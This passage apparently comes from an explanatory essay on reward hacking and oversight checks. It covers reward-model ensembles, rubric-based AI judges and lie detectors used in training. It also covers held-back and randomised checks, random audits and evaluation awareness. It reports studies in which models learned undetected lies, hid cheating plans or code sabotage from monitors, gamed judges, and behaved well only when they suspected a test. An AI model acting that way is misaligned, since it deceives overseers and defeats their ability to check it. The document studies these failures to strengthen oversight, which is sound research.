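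All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they disagreed on answers that were selected for a high score or written by a model trained to get one. Two reward models with separate pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. When one reward model chose an answer, others with the same pretraining tended to overrate it too.

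The likely reason is that human comparisons cover only a small part of what a language model can write. A reward model learns in pretraining which texts resemble one another, and fine-tuning attaches preferences to the features it already has. Those features determine how it scores texts unlike the ones people compared. Five copies with the same features will score such texts in much the same way, even if they saw the data in different orders. Separate pretraining helps, but the separately pretrained models still had the same design, learned from samples of the same text collection, and were fine-tuned on the same comparisons.

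Even the more varied ensembles missed some large changes, because every member rewarded them. About 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists, but after training for helpfulness about half of the model's answers were. Training for quality doubled the length of the model's summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter, with numbers left out. Eisenstein and colleagues note that disagreement within an ensemble is a good measure of uncertainty for borderline cases but a poor one far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

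The grading had a similar weakness, because the larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. The researchers found more over-optimization when they used a general language model as the judge instead.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models, while using less compute. The rest of each separate model is therefore probably contributing little that is new, which is another hint that fine-tuning adds little diversity.

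Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that numerical scores, like votes, cannot by themselves reveal an error that all the judges share. In their experiment, a very small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges chose among them. Together the judges overstated quality less than single judges did and picked slightly better answers. No other way of combining their scores, including the minimum and weights based on how their errors correlated, clearly beat the plain mean. The mean picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among their 32 answers.

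### One rubric and several judges

By 2026 reward models were one of several common sources of reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two others: AI judges, which replace human raters but have their own blind spots, and programs such as unit tests, which check the final result but not how the model got there. For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often give an AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

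Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against one such judge and used a panel of three stronger models from different companies only for evaluation. They took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the last checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. This share measures the effect of selection more directly than a falling score does, because it shows that later gains on the weak judge were less likely to be real than earlier ones.

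The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. So putting the two on one panel might have helped less than one would expect from their different makers and sizes.

A stronger judge also could not make up for the rubric's gaps. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges of the same quality who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% went to checking whether the answer was true or penalising things it should leave out. Adding more judges with the same rubric would not have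 closed this gap.

In Yang and colleagues' ordinary runs on medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% after 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They then left out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not always earn a reward. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by up to 7 points, but that score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 without the change.

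Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria cover nearly the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, the requirement is missing only 12.5% of the time. The researchers got better results by leaving out similar criteria together. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training starts, and this could be combined with either method.

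There is less evidence about rewards that mix different kinds of check. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI agents, describes training an agent against an automatic verifier that used an AI judge for some of its checks. The agent learned to get passes from the judge without doing the task. The problem ended when the developers added a check on the style of the output that did not depend on the task. They chose that check after seeing the failure, so the case is a good example of Schupbach's advice to target a particular rival explanation, but weak evidence that a mixture chosen in advance would prevent this kind of exploitation.

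### Four judges and a few true answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model directly against several AI judges. A small language model solved school mathematics problems, and a judge without access to the answers estimated the probability that each solution was correct. At first the model acted as its own judge. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with training on the true answers. After much longer training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

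They then used four judges from different model families, one of which was still the model itself, and averaged the logarithms of the judges' probabilities. This gives a lot of weight to a judge that assigns a very low probability. If three judges put the probability at 90% and the fourth at 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 29%. The model therefore couldn't earn a high reward by fooling just one judge. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before, because the model found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the answer was wrong.

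Giving the judge a few correct answers helped much more than adding judges did. When the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model presumably could not tell which solutions the judge would check against a correct answer, so a general habit of persuading the judge was risky on every problem. The experiment used only one easy task and small models, but its result fits the research on panels, in which a small trusted set could reveal errors that agreement could not.

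For tasks without a correct answer, the equivalent is occasional expert judgment. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one model to write short stories and another to plan research, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. They counted the improvement from training on the expert's scores as 100%. When trained against a weak judge, the models over-optimized within a few hundred steps and achieved only 8% of that improvement on stories and 39% on research plans.

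The researchers then retrained the weak judge at intervals on the expert's written assessments of the model's latest work. This achieved about 80% of the full improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments, and all of it on research plans with 10 times fewer. Changing the judge's instructions was less effective, even when they combined the three best versions. The first judge had been accurate about answers the model no longer gave, so fresh assessments helped by covering the kinds it had started to produce.

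### Staying where the checks still work

Another approach is to keep the model close enough to a reference system that its checks stay accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as the breakdown of a correlation between the proxy and the true reward that held for the reference system. They prove that penalising distance from that system can prevent reward hacking, if developers measure the distance suitably.

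A short calculation shows why. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from their averages for the reference system, and let c be their correlation there. The true reward then has one part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. Training can push the remainder down, but only by changing how often the system does various things. This gives a guaranteed minimum:

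true gain ≥ c × proxy gain − √(1 − c²) × D

D is the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference system's behaviour, where r is how often the new system does a given thing divided by how often the reference system did it.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 if the distance D is 1. If D is 2, the minimum is −0.4, so the same proxy gain could come with a true loss. Better checks and shorter distances can substitute for each other. For example, raising the correlation to 0.9 brings the minimum at D = 2 back to just above zero. An ensemble can raise the correlation by averaging out separate errors. This may partly explain why Coste and colleagues needed a much smaller penalty with five reward models than with one.

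The usual KL penalty compares the choices that the trained system and a reference system make in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often each combination of situation and action occurs, because many small changes in choices can lead the trained system into situations that the reference system never reached. Their penalty reduced reward hacking more than the usual one in four realistic settings, including training from human feedback. However, penalizing distance from the reference system also limits real improvement, and it protects only what was already good about that system.

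### Training with a lie detector

Some checks use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One such check is a lie detector, a statistical classifier that estimates from these activations whether an answer is deceptive. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when developers use such a detector in training.

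The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted the facts. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help simulated raters label the rest. The raters scored lies above truthful answers, but if the detector flagged an answer, a more careful reviewer examined it. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to tell only lies that the detector missed.

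The results depended strongly on the detector's hit rate, which is the share of lies it catches, and on the training method. One method, GRPO, has the model write several answers of its own to each question and reinforces the better ones. The other, DPO, learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so the model does not try out answers during training. Three of the trained models illustrate the pattern:

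| Training method | Detector's hit rate | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the hit rate fell below about 70–75%. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed under 25% for realistic hit rates.

The jump did not occur because the average lie paid better than the truth. With a hit rate of t, a lie chosen at random earns

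2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

On average, a lie scores more than the truth's 1 point only if the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. At a hit rate of 57%, a random lie scores an average of 0.29. The model learned to lie anyway because it could try many answers and find the kinds of lie that the detector missed. As with the checks in the previous section, the detector's accuracy on ordinary lies poorly predicted its accuracy on the lies that training selected.

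The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also mattered, mostly for middling detectors. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of lies close to zero, but with a penalty coefficient (β) below 0.05, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty kept the model honest because the starting model was already fairly honest. It would be less useful for a model that already tended to deceive.

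Cundy and Gleave think the models trained with the best detectors stayed honest because successful lies were too rare in the data for the reward model to learn to reward them. This may not last as models improve. When they used a more powerful reward model, they generally found more deception at the same hit rate, and they expect larger models to learn from fewer examples. But detectors also tend to be more accurate on larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend with size across models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

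### Whether to train against diverse checks

These results bear on a dispute among AI safety researchers over whether to use more checks in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, tentatively favours doing so if the checks are strong and diverse and developers keep others for evaluation. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) The essay quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of models: "Everything we do in model training involves taking some proxy for desired behavior". Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on proxies for a model's behaviour but forbid it for its internals. On this view, researchers need experiments to find out which proxies are safe to train on.

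The essay also sets out the opposing case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that are harder to detect. The alignment researcher John Wentworth applies the argument to ordinary human feedback as well. He argues that rewarding answers that look good removes the problems people can see and leaves the hidden ones, which makes what remains harder to fix. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, argues that a fixed judge may fail to keep a model aligned as it continues to learn, because the model will find ways to fool the judge if training against it is powerful, and weak training may not be able to pull the model back after a long drift.

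The rising share of false credits in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues and the lies that emerged under GRPO are direct evidence that training selects for what a check misses. But Yudkowsky claims that training does this only partly, so honest outcomes do not refute him. They show that selection for honesty can dominate, and Cundy and Gleave identified conditions that make this more likely. The results do count against a blanket rule that training on a detector must produce a better liar.

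There is less evidence on whether using different kinds of check helps. Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues found that ensembles help, but the members were all reward models. Rentschler and Roberts used four judges from different model families, but all four answered the same question about the same text. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement among those judges was closer to reliability than to validity. Their failure is therefore strong evidence against relying on several similar judges, but weaker evidence against relying on several kinds of check.

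The essay's best example of using different kinds of checks comes from Anthropic, where researchers trained a model to put hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model's written reasoning helped it do this when its only monitor saw just the code, and also when its only monitor saw both the code and the reasoning. When the model faced both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped. This supports the case for diverse checks, but one series of experiments can't rule out a way past both monitors.

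In an experiment at OpenAI that seems to provide contrary evidence, researchers penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing the plan. But the monitor had access only to the reasoning, not to the model's actions. Josh Levy, commenting on the work, argued that if the monitor had also checked the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

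Whether the checks reward the same behavior may matter as much as how many there are. The essay cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues suggesting that rewarding a model's reasoning makes the reasoning less informative only when that reward conflicts with the reward on the model's output. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the checks did conflict, because the raters preferred a lie whenever the detector missed it. A developer whose other checks also reward honesty has an easier problem, but often cannot tell where those checks reward a convincing mistake.

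## Holding checks back, reusing them and choosing them at random

A developer can look for convincing mistakes with a held-back check, whose results play no part in training the system it judges. In an earlier example, training against three checks produced 550 good systems and 450 bad ones that also passed, so the odds that a system was good were about 1.2:1. Suppose a held-back fourth check passes 90% of good systems and 10% of bad ones. It passes 495 of the 550 good systems and 45 of the 450 bad ones, which raises the odds to 11:1 for a system that passes. The fourth check is no more accurate than the other three originally were, but it is more useful now because training never rewarded a system for fooling it.

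### Degrees of holding back

The figure of 11:1 assumes that the tricks that fool the trained checks have no effect on the fourth. If a share s of the bad systems use a trick that fools it too, then

false-pass rate of the held-back check = s + (1 − s) × 10%

| Share of bad systems whose trick also fools the held-back check | Bad systems that pass it, out of 450 | Odds that a passing system is good |
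|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 11:1 |
| 10% | 86 | 5.8:1 |
| 25% | 146 | 3.4:1 |
| 50% | 248 | 2.0:1 |
| 100% | 450 | 1.1:1 |

Holding a check back is therefore a matter of degree, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out, because its value depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the checks used in training. Neel Nanda's example is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as deception from a model's activations. If developers train a model against one fixed probe, a new probe fitted afterwards will probably still work. If they refit the probe every 100 steps and keep training against it, the model may learn to represent deception in a way that no such probe can detect, including a newly fitted one.

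Bronson Schoen, commenting on Nanda's argument, thinks that everything depends on having a detector held back from training. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and then its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may only have stopped showing it, and there is nothing further back to check. Nanda replies that researchers have many ways of reading activations, and that one may still work when another fails. Both treat the overlap between these methods as something to measure, but Schoen expects AI companies to adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things.

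A check can also influence training even when nobody trains on it directly. The training data may describe the check, or the developer may drop training methods whose models failed it.

One experiment would measure the overlap directly. Researchers would take several detection methods and some models with known faults, and train the models against one of the methods. They would then record how much less often the faults appeared, and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting the faults that remained. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes a suitable test bed, in which AI agents audit models with planted faults so that researchers can repeat the comparison. Marks estimates that an early model of this kind took 8 to 12 person-months to build and that a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objects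 that planted faults may not resemble the most worrying ones, because current models are bad at concealing their aims. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much the other methods would degrade on a model that concealed its aims well.

### When training on a check is worth the loss

Matt MacDermott argues for holding checks back using the comparison made earlier. With a single check, drawing fresh candidates gave odds of 1:1 that a system was good, while training against the check left the odds at 1:9. This argument assumes that training affects only how systems do on the check, but training can also change how many systems are good, and so the odds before the check.

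Training on a check is worthwhile if it raises those odds by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass. Suppose that rewarding the check early in training, while the models are too weak to fake it, raises the share of good systems from 10% to 60%. By the end every system passes, so the check no longer works as a test. But the odds that a system is good are 1.5:1, better than the 1:1 from drawing. If the share had risen only to 40%, the odds would have been 0.67:1, and holding the check back would have been better.

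Early training may matter most if a model's values become harder to change as it learns. The ability to fake a check also tends to develop later in training. But training on some checks does harm. A model that admits few mistakes may have made few, or it may be dishonest. Rewarding models for admitting few mistakes could make honest but slightly flawed models dishonest.

The number of attempts a developer can afford also matters, because drawing fresh candidates usually takes several. A developer who can afford only one should care more about the share of good systems than about how well the check still works at the end. A developer who can afford more may do even better by applying good checks to cheap trial runs to find and abandon training methods that produce bad systems. This improves the share of good systems without rewarding any model for passing, although the developer still selects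 methods by their results on the checks.

### Putting up bumpers

The fullest plan of this kind is Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Sam Bowman. It concerns AI systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand training well enough to predict whether an attempt will produce a model with the intended aims, so the plan is to catch failures and try again, as bumpers along a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutters.

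Developers would train a model as usual and audit it at several points with many methods in parallel. They might examine its internals, try to provoke bad behaviour, or prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant. After an alarm, they would look for the cause, rewind training as far as necessary, change something and train again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and restart the process if there were a serious warning.

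Bowman thinks that no single method would be reliable enough, but that about half a dozen largely independent ones, each built to a high standard, should catch any dangerous fault in a model of this ability. To evade them all, the model would have to keep its intentions out of both its activations and its written reasoning. It would also have to tell real opportunities from artificial tests, without being much cleverer than the people checking it. Bowman predicts that the process will probably end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that gets through will then very likely have the intended aims.

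Part of the evidence is that researchers had seen essentially no natural case of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because researchers would not have seen a fault that no test could catch. Bowman also wants researchers who know every bumper to try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. Success would reveal a gap, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, since they can try only a few of the possible misaligned models.

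Bowman acknowledges that the plan has limits. Warning signs may be ambiguous, and each new attempt may be slow and expensive, so the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time. Models well beyond human ability may find ways past the bumpers that no human tester would think of. Repetition is also dangerous, because each round of catching a fault and retraining selects slightly for models that evade the bumpers. Bowman thinks developers with excellent versions of all the bumpers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of rounds could be too many if they have only two or three bumpers and some bad luck.

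The running example shows how both could be true. At first, bad systems pass all three checks 0.1% of the time, and the odds that a system passing all three is good are 81:1. If each repair doubled this pass rate and changed nothing else, the rate would be 3.2% after five repairs. Of the original 1,000 candidates, 72.9 good ones would still pass, but the number of bad ones passing would rise from 0.9 to 28.8, and the odds would fall to about 2.5:1. By the tenth repair, practically every bad system would pass. If each repair instead raised the rate by a thousandth of its value, the odds would still be about 30:1 after a thousand repairs.

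Repairs can also make systems better. If each repair doubled both the odds that a system was good before any check and the rate at which bad systems passed, the two effects would cancel and the odds would stay at 81:1. So it matters a lot whether the developer finds the cause of an alarm or only makes the alarm stop. Bowman also advises adding new bumpers late in the process, especially after many rounds. In the example, a fresh check with the original error rates would raise the odds after five repairs from 2.5:1 to about 23:1.

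### How many questions a data set can answer

Bowman does not estimate how quickly bumpers become less reliable with reuse. Computer scientists have worked this out for a simpler check, a set of test examples that analysts keep out of training and use to score their models. Each score may influence what the analyst tries next, so information about the test examples gradually gets into the models.

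*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only scores. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits 400 random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits the majority answer to each question. Each kept sheet matches the hidden answers slightly better than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. Its expected score is about 57%, or about 61% after 1,000 random sheets, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the false gain grows roughly as √(k/n).

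Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, surveys how many questions an analyst can answer with a data set. Each question asks for an average over the whole population, such as a model's accuracy, and every answer must be within α of the truth. The last column below assumes 100,000 examples and a maximum error of 5 percentage points. It ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

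| Questions and answers | Examples needed for k questions | Rough number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst fixes all questions in advance and gets exact averages | log(k) / α² | e²⁵⁰ |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, exact averages | k / α² | 250 |
| Each question may depend on earlier answers, averages with added noise | √k / α² | 62,500 |

Adding random noise to every answer increases the number of safe questions from 250 to 250 squared, or 62,500. Although noise makes each answer less accurate, it hides the effect of any one example, so the analyst can learn about the population but little about which examples are in the sample. Exact answers can reveal the sample. In the extreme case, the last digits of a single average could encode every example in the data. The analyst could then propose a rule that is right on exactly those examples and useless elsewhere, and the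 second answer, about how accurate that rule is, would be completely wrong.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proves that a data set can be used to answer nearly exponentially many adaptive questions, but the method takes an impractical amount of computing. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee accurate answers to many more than n² of them. An analyst who needs only a few rounds may not need noise. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) notes that with two rounds it can be better to split the data and use a fresh half each time.

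Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout that reveals less about its data. An algorithm compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst gets back the training score and learns only that it was about right. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout score with some noise added, and uses up part of a fixed budget. The analyst can ask a number of questions exponential in the holdout's size, as long as they overfit at most about the square of that size times.

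To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst chose 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout, it appeared to be over 63% accurate. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find variables that did predict the label. The experiments used looser settings than the proof requires, so this part of the evidence is experimental.

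Blum and Hardt's own rule is simpler. A contest's leaderboard publishes a contestant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score. Random answer sheets then reveal very little, because each improvement makes the next one harder to get by luck. The error of the published best score is at most about (log(k)/n)^(1/3), a bound that grows very slowly with the number of submissions. A contestant can partly evade this protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for this case, but the data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

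In both designs, a result that only confirms what the analyst already had does little to make the check less reliable. The same should be true of bumpers, since a developer learns little from a clean audit but a lot from an alarm and the investigation that follows. Unfortunately, developers need the details from that investigation to make a proper repair. They also have no formula for how many alarms they can act on before the audit becomes unreliable, because the proofs concern averages over independent examples, and an audit for hidden aims doesn't produce such an average.

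The proofs also cover only errors caused by chance in the choice of examples. If a judge gives long answers higher scores than they deserve, it will do so on new examples too, and neither adding noise nor using a fresh test set from the same source will correct the bias.

### How much reuse has damaged real benchmarks

Machine-learning contests provide a good natural experiment on overfitting. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, usually divides the hidden test data at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, while the private part decides the final ranking. If they had overfitted the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

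*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Any overfitting among the best entries typically accounted for less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The clear exceptions had unusual test data. One contest had only 90 public test examples, another used about 4,000 recordings from just seven people, and a third had public and private test data from different distributions.

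*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new tests as on the old ones. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one on the new test, whereas overfitting would have made the later gains shrink. Blum and Hardt offer the explanation that analysts who use a test only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the leaderboard rule.

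The evidence is reassuring about people who submit models and look at scores, but it is less relevant to a training process that uses the check to grade millions of answers, or to developers who can choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice and found that testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points. On the Arena's scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons.

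A benchmark can also stop being useful without overfitting, when most models get nearly everything right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks no longer distinguished models well. Expert-curated benchmarks lasted longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

Leakage does more damage than reuse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four base models (language models before any fine-tuning). After answering a benchmark question, some went on to write out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, including one with its original typo. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first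 to last of the four. This correction is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. Two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points each.

Agents show signs of the same problem. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its hidden tests check that each voice stays within a set range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the task's instructions, it stated all four ranges. In ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, it mentioned apparent hidden requirements on nine, compared with one for its predecessor. On 89 coding tasks from another benchmark, its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on slightly changed versions, though some of the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Once a test's hidden rules reach the training data, the test is no longer a held-back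 check, even if the developer never meant to train on it.

### Bases that nobody can prepare for

If the checker chooses the check at random after the object is fixed, nobody can have prepared the object for that particular check. Testing whether a number is prime provides an example with a proof. The Fermat test can mistake 561 for a prime, because 561 is composite but passes for every base that shares no factor with it. The Miller–Rabin test examines the same calculation more closely, using the fact that if n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1.

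1. Write n − 1 as a power of 2 times an odd number d. For 561, this is 560 = 16 × 35.
2. Choose a base a and find the remainder of a^d on division by n. For base 2, the remainder of 2³⁵ is 263.
3. Square repeatedly, keeping the remainder each time. This gives 166, 67, 1 and 1.
4. Reject n if the last remainder is not 1, or if a remainder other than 1 or n − 1 has the square 1.

The Fermat test checks only the last remainder, which is 1, so 561 passes. The Miller–Rabin test rejects 561 because 67 squared leaves a remainder of 1, which could not happen if 561 were prime.

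Every prime passes for every base, while any odd composite passes for at most a quarter of them. If the checker draws 20 bases at random after the number is fixed, the probability that a composite passes for all of them is at most

(1/4)²⁰ = 4⁻²⁰, or about one in a trillion

This holds no matter who chose the number or how much they know about the test, as long as they cannot predict the bases. The random draws make the 20 checks independent for any given number, so the checker does not have to argue that the checks have different causes or assumptions. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separate programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Composite numbers also differ in how many bases they pass the test with, but none passes with more than a quarter of them.

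Fixed bases give no such guarantee. According to *Primality Testing Revisited*, the first release of the algebra program Axiom always used the same ten primes, from 3 to 31. In *Rabin-Miller primality test*, Arnault (1995) constructed composites that passed the test for every base used by another program, ScratchPad. Such numbers are very unlikely to turn up by accident, so testing the program on random numbers would not have revealed the weakness.

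The weakness matters for security, because some encryption is easy to break if a number that should be prime is composite. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) built composites to fool widely used software. The library OpenSSL accepted some of them with probability 1/16, although its advertised error rate was 2⁻⁸⁰. That rate was for randomly generated numbers, which need very few rounds. For a number chosen to fool the test, two random bases guarantee only that the error rate is at most (1/4)², or 1/16. Another library, GNU GMP, always accepted certain composites when it ran the recommended minimum number of rounds, which could not have happened if its bases had been unpredictable.

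*Fooling primality tests on smartcards* (2020) recommends two defences, random bases and the Baillie–PSW test. Albrecht and colleagues also promote Baillie–PSW, which combines a Miller–Rabin test with a Lucas test that relies on a different property of primes. This is triangulation in Campbell's sense, and it appears to work well, but its resistance to chosen numbers is only a conjecture, whereas there is a proof for random bases.

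The proof depends on every composite failing for most bases. Random choice doesn't help if a bad object passes every check in the pool, as 561 does with the Fermat test. For properties such as honesty, nobody has proved that every bad system would fail a large share of the available checks.

The object must also be fixed before the checks are drawn. When Yang and colleagues left out randomly chosen criteria during training, the model kept changing and eventually met all the criteria. A random draw at the end of training would have been closer to the Miller–Rabin test.

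### Random audits

A random audit applies the same idea to a long list of actions. After an agent has finished its work, an auditor picks some items at random and examines them closely. If a share f of the items is bad and the auditor examines m of them, then

P(the audit misses every bad item) ≈ (1 − f)^m

If 10% of an agent's patches are bad, a random audit of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If 1% are bad, the auditor needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. These figures hold whichever patches the agent chose to fake. But if only one patch in 10,000 is bad, an audit of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Random audits are therefore good at revealing frequent cheating but unlikely to prevent a single disastrous act.

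They can also deter cheating. Suppose that a fake earns g if nobody audits it and costs L if somebody does. With an audit rate of q, faking loses on average if

q > g / (g + L)

If the penalty is 99 times the gain, auditing just over 1% of items is enough. The few correct answers that Rentschler and Roberts gave their judge may have deterred the model in this way.

An agent being audited must not be able to tell which items will be examined, at least until its work is finished. The contractors in Texarkana could teach the answers to particular test items because they knew which items would be on the test. If the examiners had drawn the items from a very large pool after the teaching was done, the contractors would have had to teach much of the subject. The agent must also be unable to alter its work or the records after the draw.

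An audit also has to give a trustworthy result on each item it examines. Occasional oversights do little harm. If 10% of patches are bad, an expert who misses a fifth of the bad ones still has a 92% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30. But if every bad patch exploits something the expert cannot see, a larger sample will not help, and a model that trains against the audits may learn to produce such patches.

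Sampling lets the auditor use a much better check. With 300 hours to review 10,000 patches, an expert can spend less than two minutes on each, or ten hours on each of 30. In ten hours, the expert could run the code, try unusual inputs and talk to users. Reviewing 30 patches this way would give a far better idea of how often the agent's patches are bad, but if just one of the 10,000 were catastrophic, the expert would almost certainly not examine it.

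## Agents that can tell when they are being checked

A random audit works only if the agent cannot tell which of its actions somebody will examine. Language models can increasingly tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test can pass any number of behavioural checks, however different they are, just as a restaurant that cleans up whenever an inspector arrives will pass inspections of its fridges, floors and staff. This can happen even if nobody has trained the system against the checks. Holding a check back or drawing it at random does not help if the system can tell that it is a check.

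### A simple model of recognition

Suppose that a bad system in the running example recognises each test with probability r and always behaves well when it does. When it does not recognise the test, it passes 10% of the time, as before. Good systems behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test. Then

P(a bad system passes one check) = r + (1 − r) × 0.1

If recognising one test says nothing about recognising the next, the probabilities multiply:

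P(a bad system passes all k checks) = [r + (1 − r) × 0.1]^k

But one clue may give away every test. For example, all the scenarios might use the same invented company. The system then recognises either all of the tests or none of them:

P(a bad system passes all k checks) = r + (1 − r) × 0.1^k

The table gives the odds that a system is good after it has passed every check. Before any check they are 1:9, or 0.11:1.

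| r | Three checks, independent recognition | Three checks, one clue | Ten checks, independent recognition | Ten checks, one clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81:1 | 81:1 | 387 million:1 | 387 million:1 |
| 10% | 12:1 | 0.80:1 | 630,000:1 | 0.39:1 |
| 50% | 0.49:1 | 0.16:1 | 15:1 | 0.08:1 |
| 90% | 0.11:1 | 0.09:1 | 0.10:1 | 0.04:1 |

Adding checks repairs much of the damage when bad systems recognise half of the tests independently, but none of it when they rely on a single clue, because half of them then pass however many checks there are. With a single clue, the floor on the false-pass rate is r, which can be close to 100%, whereas the floor in the common-cause formula could never exceed the 10% false-pass rate of a single check. At r = 90%, passing a check counts slightly against a system, because bad systems pass each check 91% of the time and good ones only 90%.

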